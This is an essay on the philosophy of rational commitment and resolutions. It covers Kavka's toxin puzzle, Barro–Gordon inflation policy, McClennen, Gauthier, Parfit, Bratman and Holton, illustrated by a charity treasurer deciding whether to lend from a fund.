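A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. At midnight a brain scanner will check whether you intend to drink it the following afternoon. If you do intend to, he will pay you a million dollars in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you will know whether you have the money hours before you would drink.

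You would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can only make you ill. You can see this tonight, so you expect not to drink the toxin, and someone who expects not to drink it does not intend to. The contract also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

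Kavka concludes that people cannot intend something just because intending it would be profitable, any more than they can believe something for that reason. Evidence limits what we can believe, and our reasons for acting limit what we can intend. Here the million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink. Kavka mentions that someone who takes pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself might still collect the money.

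The treasurer could face a similar problem. Suppose that on Wednesday a donor offers the charity £5,000 if he is convinced that she will never borrow from the fund. He would probably notice if she lied. By Friday the gift is in the bank and he can't take it back. She can now do another £500 of good by making the loan to her neighbour. The charity got the gift because she intended to refuse such loans, and it will keep the gift whether or not she refuses this one.

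Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, calls benefits like this the "autonomous effects" of a decision, meaning that they do not come from the act decided on. He finds them in law too. An order of nuns wanted to turn two burnt-out buildings in Manhattan into a homeless shelter, but the city refused a permit because the building code required a lift, which the nuns' religious rule forbade them to use. Verbeek expects that a judge committed to the law would also have refused it, although the shelter would have done a great deal of good. Judges' commitment to the law lets citizens predict what courts will do, and one sensible exception would not undo that benefit.

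### The policy-maker's temptation

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found the same structure in government policy. A government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain might announce that it will never build dams there. But once people have built houses on the plain, the government's best choice is to protect them. People who foresee this will build the houses despite the announcement.

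Robert Barro and David Gordon worked out a simple version for inflation in 1983. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that the public expects. The policy-maker wants to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation. If prices rise more than workers and firms expected when they agreed on wages, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. The positive number b measures how much this extra employment is worth.

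By the time the policy-maker acts, the public has formed its expectations, so she can't change πᵉ. A small increase in inflation adds π to the harm and b to the benefit per unit of increase. She therefore gains by raising inflation until π equals b, whatever the public expected. The table shows the results for b = 4.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss | Loss if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
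| The public believes in a zero-inflation rule and she keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The public believes in the rule and she breaks it | 0 | b | −½b² | −8 |
| There is no rule | b | b | ½b² | 8 |

Without a rule, people know that she will choose b, so they expect it. Because nobody is surprised, employment doesn't rise, and the country gets inflation with no benefit. She has made no mistake, since b was the best choice given what people expected. She also isn't acting against the public, because she and they want the same things.

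So the rule is the best one to have, since it gives a loss of 0 rather than ½b². But breaking it gives an even lower loss, −½b². Announcing the rule doesn't help her if people understand the formula, because they will expect her to break it.

Whether the fear of losing the public's trust would hold her to the rule depends on how long trust takes to return and how much weight she gives to later losses. Suppose that after a breach people expect inflation of b for one year and then trust her again. Breaking the rule reduces her loss by ½b² this year and increases it by ½b² next year. If she gives next year's losses even slightly less weight than this year's, the breach is still worthwhile after she has counted its effect on the rule, so it is an exception case. If trust takes two years to return and she weights each year's losses at 90% of the previous year's, the later losses are 1.71 times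 this year's reduction, and she should keep the rule. But an official in her last year of office who cares only about losses during her term would still gain by breaking it, because the later losses come after she leaves.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) draws choices like these as trees and compares the ways an agent might move through them. The tree below applies his method to the treasurer. It assumes that an accountant would charge £1,000 to act as second signatory and would never approve a loan. The figures are the total good done by the gift and the loan, less the accountant's fee.

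```
Wednesday
├── Hire the accountant: donor gives, no loan ........ £4,000
└── Rely on her own word
    ├── Donor gives
    │   ├── Friday: she refuses the loan ............. £5,000
    │   └── Friday: she makes the loan ............... £5,500
    └── Donor does not give
        └── Friday: she makes the loan ............... £500
```

A naive treasurer (McClennen's word is "myopic") plans on Wednesday to refuse all loans and doesn't ask herself what she will want to do on Friday. If the gift arrived, she would make the loan, because £5,500 is more than £5,000. The donor can tell this and gives nothing, so she ends up with £500.

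A "sophisticated" treasurer works backwards from Friday. She sees that she would make the loan and concludes that the donor won't trust her word, so she hires the accountant and gets £4,000. Ulysses was sophisticated when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

McClennen points out that a sophisticated agent gives up freedom and flexibility as well as the fee, and that Ulysses risked a mutiny while he was tied up. If someone's life depended on a loan, the treasurer would have to persuade the accountant to change his mind before five o'clock. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, adds that people often can't find a suitable way to bind themselves.

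McClennen's "resolute" treasurer decides on Wednesday to refuse, and on Friday she refuses because that was the best plan. The donor can tell this about her too, so he gives, and she gets £5,000. No treasurer reaches the £5,500 branch if the donor is as perceptive as the example assumes.

In McClennen's account of resolute choice, the agent may change her plan if she learns something new about the outcomes. A plea to save someone's life might be news to the treasurer, but a safe loan worth £500 is the sort of request she expected. McClennen also accepts that the case for being resolute is weaker if the agent doubts her own ability to choose rationally.

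### The separability principle

A critic who says the resolute treasurer is irrational must rely on what McClennen calls the separability principle. It requires an agent at any point in a decision tree to choose as she would if she faced the remaining options with no earlier choices behind her. A new treasurer might take over on Friday morning, having made no plans or promises, and find the £5,000 already in the bank. If she cares only about results, she will make the loan. Separability requires the old treasurer to do the same.

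McClennen rejects separability but still judges plans by their results. He considers several defences of the principle. One is that a past decision can cause a present act only through what the agent wants now. He agrees, but replies that the agent may now have a reason to do what she decided earlier. Another defence is that consistency requires separability. McClennen answers that after forty years of debate, many people have the opposite intuition.

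Defenders of the principle also can't say that accepting it makes an agent better off, since it costs the sophisticated treasurer £1,000. McClennen bases his main argument on this loss. Decision theorists tell naive agents to become sophisticated because sophisticated agents do better, and he argues that sophisticated agents should become resolute for the same reason.

However, only the resolute treasurer has to do something that looks worse at the time. When the sophisticated treasurer hires the accountant on Wednesday, she is choosing £4,000 over £500. The resolute treasurer has to refuse a loan on Friday, even though making it would raise the total from £5,000 to £5,500. The charity got the gift because she is resolute, but by Friday it keeps the gift whatever she does.

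McClennen could reply that anyone who considers only what can still change on Friday has already assumed separability. That is true, but it doesn't show that separability is false. The £1,000 she saves by not hiring an accountant is clearly a reason, on Wednesday, to want to be resolute, but McClennen needs a further argument that it is a reason to refuse on Friday.

### Gauthier's argument for drinking the toxin

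The philosopher David Gauthier tried to supply one in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition to choose in a certain way, it is rational to make the choices that express it. He applied this mainly to the prisoner's dilemma. In Andreou's version, two bank robbers will each serve two years if both stay silent and eleven years if both inform on each other. Whatever one does, the other can take a year off his own sentence by informing, so if each does what is best for himself, both serve eleven years.

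Gauthier called people who always take the best option open to them "straightforward maximisers". A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, and does not let known cheats exploit her. Her disposition benefits her only if others can recognise it well enough.

The treasurer's figures show how reliably the donor must be able to tell a treasurer who would refuse the loan from one who would make it. Let p be the chance that the donor trusts the first kind, and q the chance that he wrongly trusts the second. If he gives nothing, either treasurer is free to make the loan.

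- A constrained treasurer can expect £5,000p + £500(1 − p), which is £500 + £4,500p.
- A straightforward treasurer can expect £5,500q + £500(1 − q), which is £500 + £5,000q.

The constrained treasurer does better if p is more than about 1.1 times q. With p at 80% and q at 40%, she can expect £4,100 and the straightforward treasurer £2,500. If donors can't tell the two apart, p equals q and the straightforward treasurer always does better. Gauthier thought people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Experiments are needed to find out how well people do this.

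Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) gives a more careful version of the argument. Two farmers would each do better if they helped each other harvest, but one farmer's crops ripen a week before the other's. The first farmer wants help now and is about to retire to Florida, so he will have nothing to gain by returning it. He is a poor deceiver, and his neighbour will help only if his promise is sincere. If he thinks a rational person would break the promise, he can't sincerely make it, and both farmers harvest alone.

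Gauthier thinks the first farmer is mistaken about his reasons. If his aim is for his life to go as well as possible, he should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects on his life, including both the acts it leads him to choose and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere promise. A way of deliberating that lets him keep useful promises does better by this test. It is therefore rational, and so is returning the help. Gauthier says the aim need not be selfish, so the treasurer could reason the same way about the good she does.

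Gauthier would drink the toxin, and he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He asks people who find this absurd to imagine a machine that would tie you to a couch before midnight and pour the toxin into your mouth the next day. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, you would surely put up with a miserable night and a day's illness for a million dollars. Simply deciding to drink would be better still, because you would get a good night's sleep.

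The example shows that a person who could simply make up her mind would be better off than one who needed the machine. But a person who uses the machine doesn't have to choose to drink. With the machine, it is rational to arrange on one day to swallow the toxin the next, and Kavka never denied this.

### When a commitment stops binding

Gauthier thinks an agent should keep a commitment if keeping it will leave her at least as well off as she would have been had she never made one. If keeping it will leave her worse off, the commitment was foolish, and she should do whatever is best now.

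Suppose you offer $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. You should still pay the $100 if it is worth that much to you, because you are no worse off than if you had made no offer. But suppose you promise to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. You would have been better off making no promise, and you should break it if doing so will cause only a minor inconvenience.

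By this test the treasurer should refuse Friday's loan, because refusing leaves her with £5,000, and without any commitment she would have had £500. But the rule would stop binding her if she had to refuse too many such loans. If each were worth £500, then by the eleventh refusal she would have given up £5,500 worth of loans for a £5,000 gift. If she expected that many requests, she could not sincerely promise never to borrow.

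Gauthier's test also limits which threats a rational agent should carry out. Two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it fall apart if the other stops helping. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves the first neighbour worse off than if he had never made it, so by this test he should not carry it out. He may do so only as part of a general policy of making threats that has left him better off overall. Gauthier concludes that a rational agent can never sincerely make an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would bring disaster on her if it failed. He had earlier defended such threats as a form of deterrence, but says he was wrong.

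### Parfit on rational irrationality

Derek Parfit had already argued, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that acquiring a useful disposition can be rational even when acting on it is not. In one of his examples, two people share a desert island, and one of them has a bomb and always carries out her threats. She has made the other her slave by threatening to blow them both up, though she has to leave him a life worth living or he would have no reason to give in. To free himself, he becomes someone who always ignores threats, and he lets her see this, so she stops threatening him. One day she forgets that he has changed and says she will blow up the island unless he gives her a coconut. He knows she means it, but he refuses, and they both die.

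Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to become someone who ignores threats, since this was his best chance of freedom, but irrational for him to die over a coconut. His reason for acquiring the disposition did not make it rational to act on it at that point, because the disposition would do no more good.

Gauthier's later test leads to the same verdict on the coconut. Refusing leaves the man worse off than if he had never acquired the disposition, since his life as a slave was still worth living. The drawback is that a man who would give in to this threat does not always ignore threats, so he can't free himself this way. Gauthier admits that no account of rational choice lets an agent do as well as possible from the point of view of every moment.

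The toxin and the treasurer's loan are different because the agent is better off even after carrying out the plan. Parfit's distinction still applies. He can say that it would be rational for the treasurer to make herself refuse, perhaps by training or by adopting a false belief about what is rational, but that she would be acting irrationally when she refused on Friday. He can accept all four claims about her rule. Gauthier denies claim 4, that a rational agent does what it knows best serves its aims, if this means judging each act separately.

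Gauthier objects that views like Parfit's leave a rational agent trying to outwit her own rationality. He claims that an account of rationality which avoids this is better, though not that this is a contradiction. Whether such an account is better depends on how far action resembles belief. If the billionaire paid people to believe that the earth is flat, they would have a good reason to acquire the belief, perhaps by seeing a hypnotist, but the payment would not be evidence that the earth is flat. Similarly, the £5,000 gift may be a good reason to become someone who refuses loans without being a reason to refuse one.

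Gauthier thinks the comparison between belief and action fails. Belief aims at truth, and whether a belief is true does not depend on how we reason. He sees no similar standard for single acts. Deliberation only has to serve the agent's aim, so we should judge it by all its effects on that aim.

### Does success prove rationality?

McClennen and Gauthier both judge a way of choosing by its success. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, argues that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a way of choosing is rational. A bad bet, for example, is still unwise if it wins. He restores the analogy with belief by comparing how well a person's life goes with how many true beliefs she has overall. A good method of choosing can lead to a bad result, just as a good method of forming beliefs sometimes produces a false one.

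That is a strong reply to anyone who infers rationality from a lucky result. It is less effective against the resolute treasurer, who expected to do better and did. Verbeek takes another argument against her from David Velleman. We can choose a theory of rational choice for the benefits of adopting it only if we assume that rational people choose what is beneficial, which is part of what the theory was supposed to establish. Verbeek hesitates to call this circular, because someone who thinks that success is the only test will not see a gap in the argument. Still, pointing to the £5,000 will not persuade anyone who doubts that the benefits of a disposition can make an act rational. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* likewise argues that Gauthier fails to show that the rationality of intending to drink carries over to drinking.

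Verbeek raises a further problem for agents whose preferences change. In McClennen's simplest decision tree, an agent like Ulysses prefers one outcome when he plans and another when he acts. Why should it count as success if resoluteness gets him what he wanted earlier? According to Verbeek, McClennen would claim an advantage for resolute choice only where the earlier and later selves agree about which outcome is best. The treasurer meets this condition, since on both days she would rather have £5,000 than £4,000. A dieter who plans at breakfast to refuse a second helping and then truly prefers it at dinner may not meet it.

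Verbeek thinks that being naive, sophisticated or resolute may each be reasonable in the right circumstances.

### Bratman on plans and regret

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman wants to explain why people should usually stick to their plans, but he does not agree that they should drink the toxin. He starts from the fact that people have little time to think and need to coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. If we reconsidered our plans whenever anything changed, we would lose most of the benefit of making them.

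Suppose you have decided to go to the theatre and find that the tickets cost more than you expected. Reconsidering how to spend the evening would take time and might upset other arrangements. Most people have habits that determine whether they reconsider in such a case. Bratman thinks that if a habit of carrying on has good enough results over the long run, it can be reasonable to carry on, even if you would have changed your plan had you stopped to think.

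Bratman sees that this invites Smart's charge of rule worship, since an agent who has a habit only for the sake of its results seems to have no reason to follow it when the results are obviously worse. He answers that when it is obvious she would do better to change her plan, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she has to reconsider. Carrying on would be what he calls "habit worship". He objects to McClennen that on the afternoon after the billionaire's offer, drinking the toxin would obviously be silly.

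So far, Bratman has given the treasurer only a good rule of thumb. He allows that a stronger policy might suit someone designing an intelligent machine. The designer can build in whatever habits of reconsidering work best overall, including resolute choice, because she doesn't have to follow them herself. The trustees are in a similar position when they look for a treasurer who never borrows. But the treasurer is a reflective agent who asks for a justification of both her rule and what she does on Friday.

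Bratman later added a condition about regret, which Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, presents as an alternative to both sophisticated and resolute choice. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, from a 1999 collection, Bratman considers a pianist who has dinner with a friend before performing each night. She plans to have only one glass of wine, because a second would spoil her playing. When the friend offers another, she briefly thinks that drinking it would be better. She also knows that she will regret it by the end of the evening if she drinks it, and be glad if she refuses. Bratman thinks this can make it rational for her to refuse, even though at dinner she ranks drinking higher. Richard Holton also defends keeping such a resolution, but his defence relies on the agent not reopening the question.

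A plan to drink the toxin fails Bratman's test. If you drink it, you will not later be glad that you stuck to your plan, because you would have had the million dollars anyway. The test therefore separates temptation, where the agent will come to favor the plan again, from the toxin puzzle, where the agent won't.

It gives the same result for Friday's loan as for the toxin. If the treasurer makes the loan, a week later her neighbour will be on the course, the £2,000 will be back in the fund and the donor's £5,000 will still be there. She will have nothing to regret, whereas she may well regret refusing. The policy-maker in her last year of office will not regret surprising the public either. Expected regret can justify keeping a rule when the wish to break it will pass, but in an exception case the agent is right that breaking the rule is better and will still think so afterwards.

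Over time, Bratman gave different reasons why the pianist's view at the end of the evening should count for more than her view at dinner. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, explains that Bratman first stressed how useful stable intentions are, and later based the regret condition on an account of what it takes for an attitude to speak for the agent. Bratman also came to think that planning is central to how people govern their own lives. If the treasurer cares about governing her life over time, she may have a reason on each occasion to do what she planned.

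Millgram, in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, describes the appeal to self-governance as an answer to the charge of being a "plan-worshipper", someone who sticks to a plan merely because it is hers. He doubts that most people care about self-governance as much as Bratman needs them to, since they have children, take jobs that put them at the mercy of an employer, and rearrange their days by mobile phone. He also thinks that a battalion commander who botches the planning of an operation he was ordered to carry out is irrational in the same way as someone who botches her own plans, although the commander is not governing himself.

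Even a treasurer who cares about governing her own life might govern it by changing her plan for a good reason. To have a reason to refuse on Friday, she would have to care about carrying out this particular plan, apart from anything it achieves. She would then be like Kavka's person who never releases herself from a promise to herself. Such a person could drink the toxin and collect the million dollars, but the results of her rule would no longer be her only reason for keeping it.

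## Resolutions and the refusal to reopen a question

Bratman requires the treasurer to reconsider her plan once it is obvious that she would do better to change it. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that a rational person can keep a resolution by never reopening the question, even if she would rationally change her mind after reopening it.

### Weakness of will and judgement shift

Philosophers traditionally define weakness of will as akrasia, which means acting against one's better judgement. Holton proposes a different definition in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003). He imagines a man who is convinced he should give up meat but goes on eating it. If the man has vowed several times to stop and has given in each time, he is weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits he has never intended to stop, he is still akratic, but most people would not call him weak-willed. Holton therefore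 defines weakness of will as unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the desires it was meant to resist.

Giving up a resolution can also be reasonable. Someone might resolve to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like. If her thirst after one day is far worse than she expected, she should drink, and carrying on would be mere stubbornness.

Holton thinks temptation usually causes *judgement shift*, a change in what a person believes is best as well as in what she wants. He draws on experiments by the psychologists Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, in which children could ring a bell to get a sweet at once or wait for a better reward. When the two rewards were similar in value, thinking about the reward for waiting made the children more likely to give in, because they valued that reward less under temptation.

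*Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort 2023) sets out how Holton explains the shift. The child's attention fixes on the sweet, she feels an urge to ring the bell, and she realises that she will probably give in. Expecting to do something she thinks is a mistake is uncomfortable, so she comes to think that it isn't one. Ferrero's (2012) review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* points out that the experiments support the shift but not this explanation. The pull of the sweet on the child's attention might be enough to cause the shift.

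On either explanation, a person whose judgement has shifted can't rely on that judgement to resist. If the treasurer's wish to help has already distorted her view of a loan, thinking harder about the loan may only give her more arguments for making it.

### Leaving the question closed

Holton answers that the agent can refuse to reconsider her resolution. He compares reopening it to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate. She may only want to feel the force of the water, but once the bolts are out she can't hold it back.

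Refusing to reconsider is different from forgetting. A smoker who is trying to stop has to notice when she is reaching for a cigarette, so she has to think about cigarettes. Holton says she can *rehearse* her resolution, reminding herself that she made it and why, without suspending it. The psychologist Walter Mischel offered children one biscuit if they rang a bell and two if they waited for an adult to come in. Some rehearsed their resolution by quietly repeating that they were waiting for two. Mostly they distracted themselves by singing, covering their eyes or, in one case, napping. Children who could see the biscuits did far worse, even if they were looking at the reward for waiting.

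Holton thinks people have enough control over their thoughts to avoid reopening a question, though that control is limited. Nobody can obey an instruction not to think of the number two, but almost anyone can obey an instruction not to do a long multiplication, because it takes many steps and a person can decline to take them. Revising a resolution is usually more like the multiplication. The idea of lending her neighbour £2,000 may occur to the treasurer without her choosing it, but to revise her resolution she would still have to check the charity's bills, work out when she can withdraw her savings and compare the neighbour's lost year with the risk to the fund, and she can choose not to start.

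### The linking principles

Someone might object that a rational person can't make a resolution if she expects she would reject it on reflection. In his lecture handout *Strength of Will* (2009), Holton answers by separating two principles that link forming an intention to what the agent expects to happen later.

- **Weak Link:** I shouldn't form an intention if I now believe that, at the time of action, I should rationally reconsider and revise it.
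- **Strong Link:** I shouldn't form an intention if I now believe that I should rationally revise it if I were to reconsider it at the time of action.

Holton's example of Homer, who resolves to go running every morning, shows the difference. Homer knows that if he reopened the question in a warm bed, he would decide to stay there, and that this decision would be rational by his own lights at that moment. Strong Link therefore forbids the resolution, while Weak Link allows it as long as he has no duty to reopen the question.

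A third principle, the *Rational Reconsideration Principle*, would impose that duty. It holds that if I now believe that reconsidering an intention at the time of action would reasonably lead me to revise it, then I should reconsider it. If this is true, anyone who breaks Strong Link also breaks Weak Link, and Homer's problem returns.

Holton rejects Strong Link with an example about a ship's commander. The instruments show an attack coming from within a 30-degree arc. The commander could calculate the attacker's exact position and fire one missile, but further attacks are on the way and will need attention. So the commander decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. If the commander reconsidered at that moment, the result would be to find the exact position and switch to a single missile. Planning the barrage and not reconsidering is still rational, because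 the time is worth more than the missiles.

The example refutes Strong Link, but an act consequentialist could accept it, since calculating would take more effort than it saved. Homer's case is more controversial because reconsidering would take him almost no effort. Holton argues that Homer should still leave the question closed, because his judgement in bed is likely to be worse than it was when he made the resolution.

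### When the agent already knows

Holton accepts that a person is irrational if she reconsiders a resolution, concludes that it would be rational to revise it, and keeps it anyway. She is not irrational if she never reconsiders, even if she would have reached the same conclusion. So a treasurer who spent Friday afternoon working out that the loan was better can't use Holton's defence. Deciding at ten to five to stop thinking about it doesn't help her because, Holton says, people who are deciding whether to reconsider are already reconsidering. The refusal to reconsider has to come from habits they formed earlier.

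To show that such habits can be rational, he imagines a god who punishes people whenever they do long division correctly. They could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would make them irrational, or avoid long division, which would only be inconvenient. But avoiding calculation doesn't help anyone who already knows the answer, and some exceptions need no calculation, as when the driver at a red light in open desert can see at once that the road is empty.

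Holton's partial reply is that reconsidering takes more than noticing a fact. The driver can see that the road is empty without asking whether to drive on, and many drivers do wait until the light changes. But if she does ask, she will have her answer immediately.

Holton's account works best for a treasurer who doesn't consider whether to make the loan. When the neighbour explains her problem, this treasurer says that the money isn't hers to lend and starts thinking about who else might have £2,000. She could have worked out from the facts she had that the loan was better, but she didn't, so claim 3 is false of her. Holton thinks we expect people to keep their agreements without considering whether to, and that someone who does consider it has had "one thought too many", even if she then complies.

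This treasurer can make her resolution honestly, even if she knows that over the years she will turn down some loans she would have recognised as better if she had looked into them. Donors can understand how she decides and still trust her, and she never acts against her own judgement. But she ignores evidence she could easily have used, which is what Sherwin objected to in the treasurer who leaves the bank's letter unopened.

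### Trait worship

Holton defends the refusal by its results. As Ferrero explains, Holton thinks that not reconsidering is rational on a particular occasion if it comes from a habit that is rational to have. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, quote his provisional rules for which habits are rational. Under these rules, it is rational to tend not to reconsider when facing the temptation the resolution was meant to overcome, or when one's judgement will be worse than it was when one made the resolution. It is rational to tend to reconsider when the reasons for the resolution no longer hold, when circumstances differ importantly from those one expected, or when the original reasoning contained an important mistake.

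Cohen and Handfield object that both sets of rules can apply at once. A patient about to enter a clinic for a painful procedure is probably a worse judge than she was at home, but she has also just learned that she fears pain more than she thought. Whether or not she reconsiders, she acts from a useful habit, so Holton seems to have to call either choice rational. The treasurer is in the same position on Friday. She made her rule to resist pleas like her friend's, but she has since learned facts about this loan that she couldn't have known then.

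Holton had already noticed that his rules can conflict. He thought this reflected a real difficulty in knowing when to reconsider, which people have to learn from experience, and that those prone to self-deception should lean towards leaving questions closed. This is sensible advice about which habits to acquire, but it doesn't explain why it is rational to follow a habit when breaking it would be better. Cohen and Handfield say that following it anyway looks like "trait-worship", by analogy with Smart's charge. They add that if Holton kept refining his rules to avoid this, he might as well say that people act rationally whenever what they do benefits them. Lyons reached the same result by adding exceptions to moral rules.

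They tentatively suggest that resolve is part of being an agent at all, whether or not it benefits the agent. Their extreme case is the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from the Underground*, who questions every reason for acting and never begins or finishes anything. A treasurer who reopened every question would be equally helpless, but she could reopen this one and leave most others closed.

### Exception or temptation?

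A person who refuses to reconsider a resolution still has to make some exceptions. Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, points out that it would be madness for Homer, who has resolved to run, to do so with an injured ankle or after a night spent looking after sick children, and that he can't list all such circumstances in advance. So he has to stay open to some reasons for not running. A cold, awful weather, soreness from yesterday, or the chance to run twice as far tomorrow is sometimes a good reason and sometimes an excuse, and Homer can't easily tell which while he is lying in a warm bed.

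The treasurer faces the same problem, since a loan can seem just as safe to her whether or not friendship has distorted her judgement. The bank's letter or her notebook might settle the matter, but she has to reopen the question to use them. If she always refuses to look, she will miss the true exceptions, but if she looks whenever a case seems exceptional, she may be tempted to break the rule when she should keep it.

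Schwenkler also describes a kind of temptation that refusing to reconsider does not prevent. In his example, he decides to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He never changes his mind, but he spends the morning fetching coffee, reformatting his bibliography and reading a book that might be relevant, telling himself each time that this is only a short break or part of the work. By noon he has added only a paragraph and a footnote. Similarly, a father who has decided to stop yelling at his children may still yell and tell himself that he is only raising his voice.

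The treasurer could break her rule this way without questioning it. She might tell herself that she isn't borrowing from the fund, just advancing her neighbour some of her own savings. A more specific rule, such as "never transfer money from this account except to pay the charity's bills", would make it harder to redescribe what she was doing, since she couldn't make the transfer without noticing that it broke the rule.

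### Liberman's objection

In his book, Holton describes a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let the first be deflected. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman (2016) asks why the second intention should hold if the first would give way. Her argument assumes that when a rational person seems to have a reason to pursue an end, and there is only one rational way to achieve it, she seems to have an equally strong reason to take that way.

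1. Temptation makes it seem to her that she has a reason to eat the doughnut.
2. She can't make sense of breaking her resolution unless she does it on purpose, so she seems to have a reason to intend to eat it.
3. She can't rationally intend both to eat it and not to eat it, so she seems to have a reason to give up her first intention.
4. She can't rationally give up that intention without reconsidering it, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider it.
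5. It would be irrational to reconsider it while intending not to, so she seems to have a reason to give up her second intention.
6. She can't rationally give that up without reconsidering it either, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider her second intention too.

The apparent reason is as strong at the end as at the beginning, so a doughnut tempting enough to overturn the first intention should also overturn the second. Adding a third intention to protect the second would not help. Liberman allows that people sometimes keep such resolutions, but she claims that the second intention is not a reliable source of resistance.

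The argument is less damaging if the agent has some reason to keep the second intention that isn't also a reason to keep the first. Liberman looks for one and finds none that is general enough, but Holton's rules suggest a candidate. Someone who judges badly when tempted has a reason not to deliberate now, which is different from a reason not to eat doughnuts. This reason applies to many resolutions. It would help a treasurer who tends to misjudge loans to friends, but not one who knew that she was judging this loan correctly.

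Liberman's own solution replaces the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. It is irrational to act against one's intentions, but people often rationally act against their desires, as when they go to work despite wanting to be at the beach. Step 5 therefore fails. She thinks the desire can survive temptation because it rests on caring about being someone who carries out their plans, which is separate from caring about doughnuts.

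Bruxvoort replies that temptation can weaken this desire too, since it makes some reasons vivid and others faint. Being effective also doesn't require keeping every resolution, and an athlete who never departs from her training plan is likely to injure herself. Bruxvoort thinks the most rational way to resist temptation is to become someone who doesn't feel it. Someone who loves running finds it easier to train for a marathon than someone who entered on a dare. This is good advice about doughnuts and marathons, but the treasurer's temptation comes from concern for her neighbour, and she would be a worse person without that concern.

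### Does willpower run out?

Holton also relies on willpower, which he describes as a faculty for refusing to reconsider. He thinks it tires with use and grows stronger with training, like a muscle. His evidence came from experiments on "ego depletion". People who had made themselves eat radishes when chocolate was available gave up sooner on a set of puzzles, and people who had suppressed their feelings during a film gave up sooner on squeezing a handgrip. Holton thought a single, exhaustible faculty best explained why such different tasks affected one another.

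In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined the published experiments and estimated the effect at 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had just exerted self-control would do worse than one who hadn't about 67% of the time. Two large replications found almost no effect. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), also led by Hagger, tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and found an effect of 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15), which lowers the 67% to about 51%. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Their results were four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was about 0.3, the size they had expected. When they included participants they had planned to exclude, the effect was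 statistically significant but still only 0.08.

Most of Holton's account survives without ego depletion. The linking principles concern what it is rational to do, whether or not refusing to reconsider is tiring. Holton admitted in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that the depletion experiments gave no evidence that willpower works by blocking reconsideration. He also had other evidence that resisting temptation takes effort: it raises pulse and blood pressure, and reformed alcoholics relapse more often when they are depressed, anxious or tired. But he loses one of his main arguments that willpower is a separate faculty, and the comparison with a tired muscle now looks doubtful. The laboratory tasks were short, however, so the replications do not settle whether months of refusing requests would wear a treasurer down.

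### Can a resolution be a reason?

Once a treasurer has reopened the question, she needs a reason to keep her resolution that still counts while she is deliberating. In *Resolutions provide reasons*, Bales and Handfield (2021) argue that the resolution itself can be such a reason. Their example is the Cookie Monster, who wants to eat less sugar. Whenever he sees cookies, he believes he can stop after one, but then he eats several. He resolves to eat cookies only at weekends. On Monday he sees some cookies, and the false belief returns. Given what he now believes and wants, he should eat one, yet it seems rational for him to refuse. They explain this by saying that a resolution gives a person a reason to act on it, provided that he formed it rationally and it is still rational to retain it.

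They argue partly that people who treat their resolutions as reasons tend to do better by their own standards, and that success is some evidence of rationality when it comes from a person's actions rather than luck. Their argument is more cautious than Gauthier's because they treat the benefits only as evidence about what is rational, which other considerations could outweigh.

Many philosophers reject the view because it seems to allow "bootstrapping", or creating a reason just by making up one's mind. Holton gives the example of a smoker for whom today's cigarette will do no noticeable harm. She has no reason to refuse it if she has resolved to stop next week, but resolving to stop today apparently gives her one. Holton avoids bootstrapping by saying that the resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider, rather than a reason not to smoke. Bales and Handfield think it does give her a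 reason not to smoke, and they answer three versions of the objection.

The first objection is that people could give themselves a reason to do something plainly irrational, such as stabbing themselves, by resolving to do it. Bales and Handfield reply that people normally couldn't form that resolution rationally, so it gives them no reason to act.

In the second, someone resolves to take one of two equally good jobs to avoid dithering all weekend. The other employer then raises its offer slightly. It would be odd if the resolution obliged her to take what is now the worse job. They reply that new information is a standard reason to reconsider, and that it takes little to justify dropping a resolution that only broke a tie.

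The third version concerns the toxin puzzle, where a resolution would seem to give a person a reason to drink the toxin after the money has arrived. The reply is that a person should abandon a resolution once it has served its purpose. For example, someone who resolves to mark essays until midnight to meet a deadline should stop at eleven if she has finished them.

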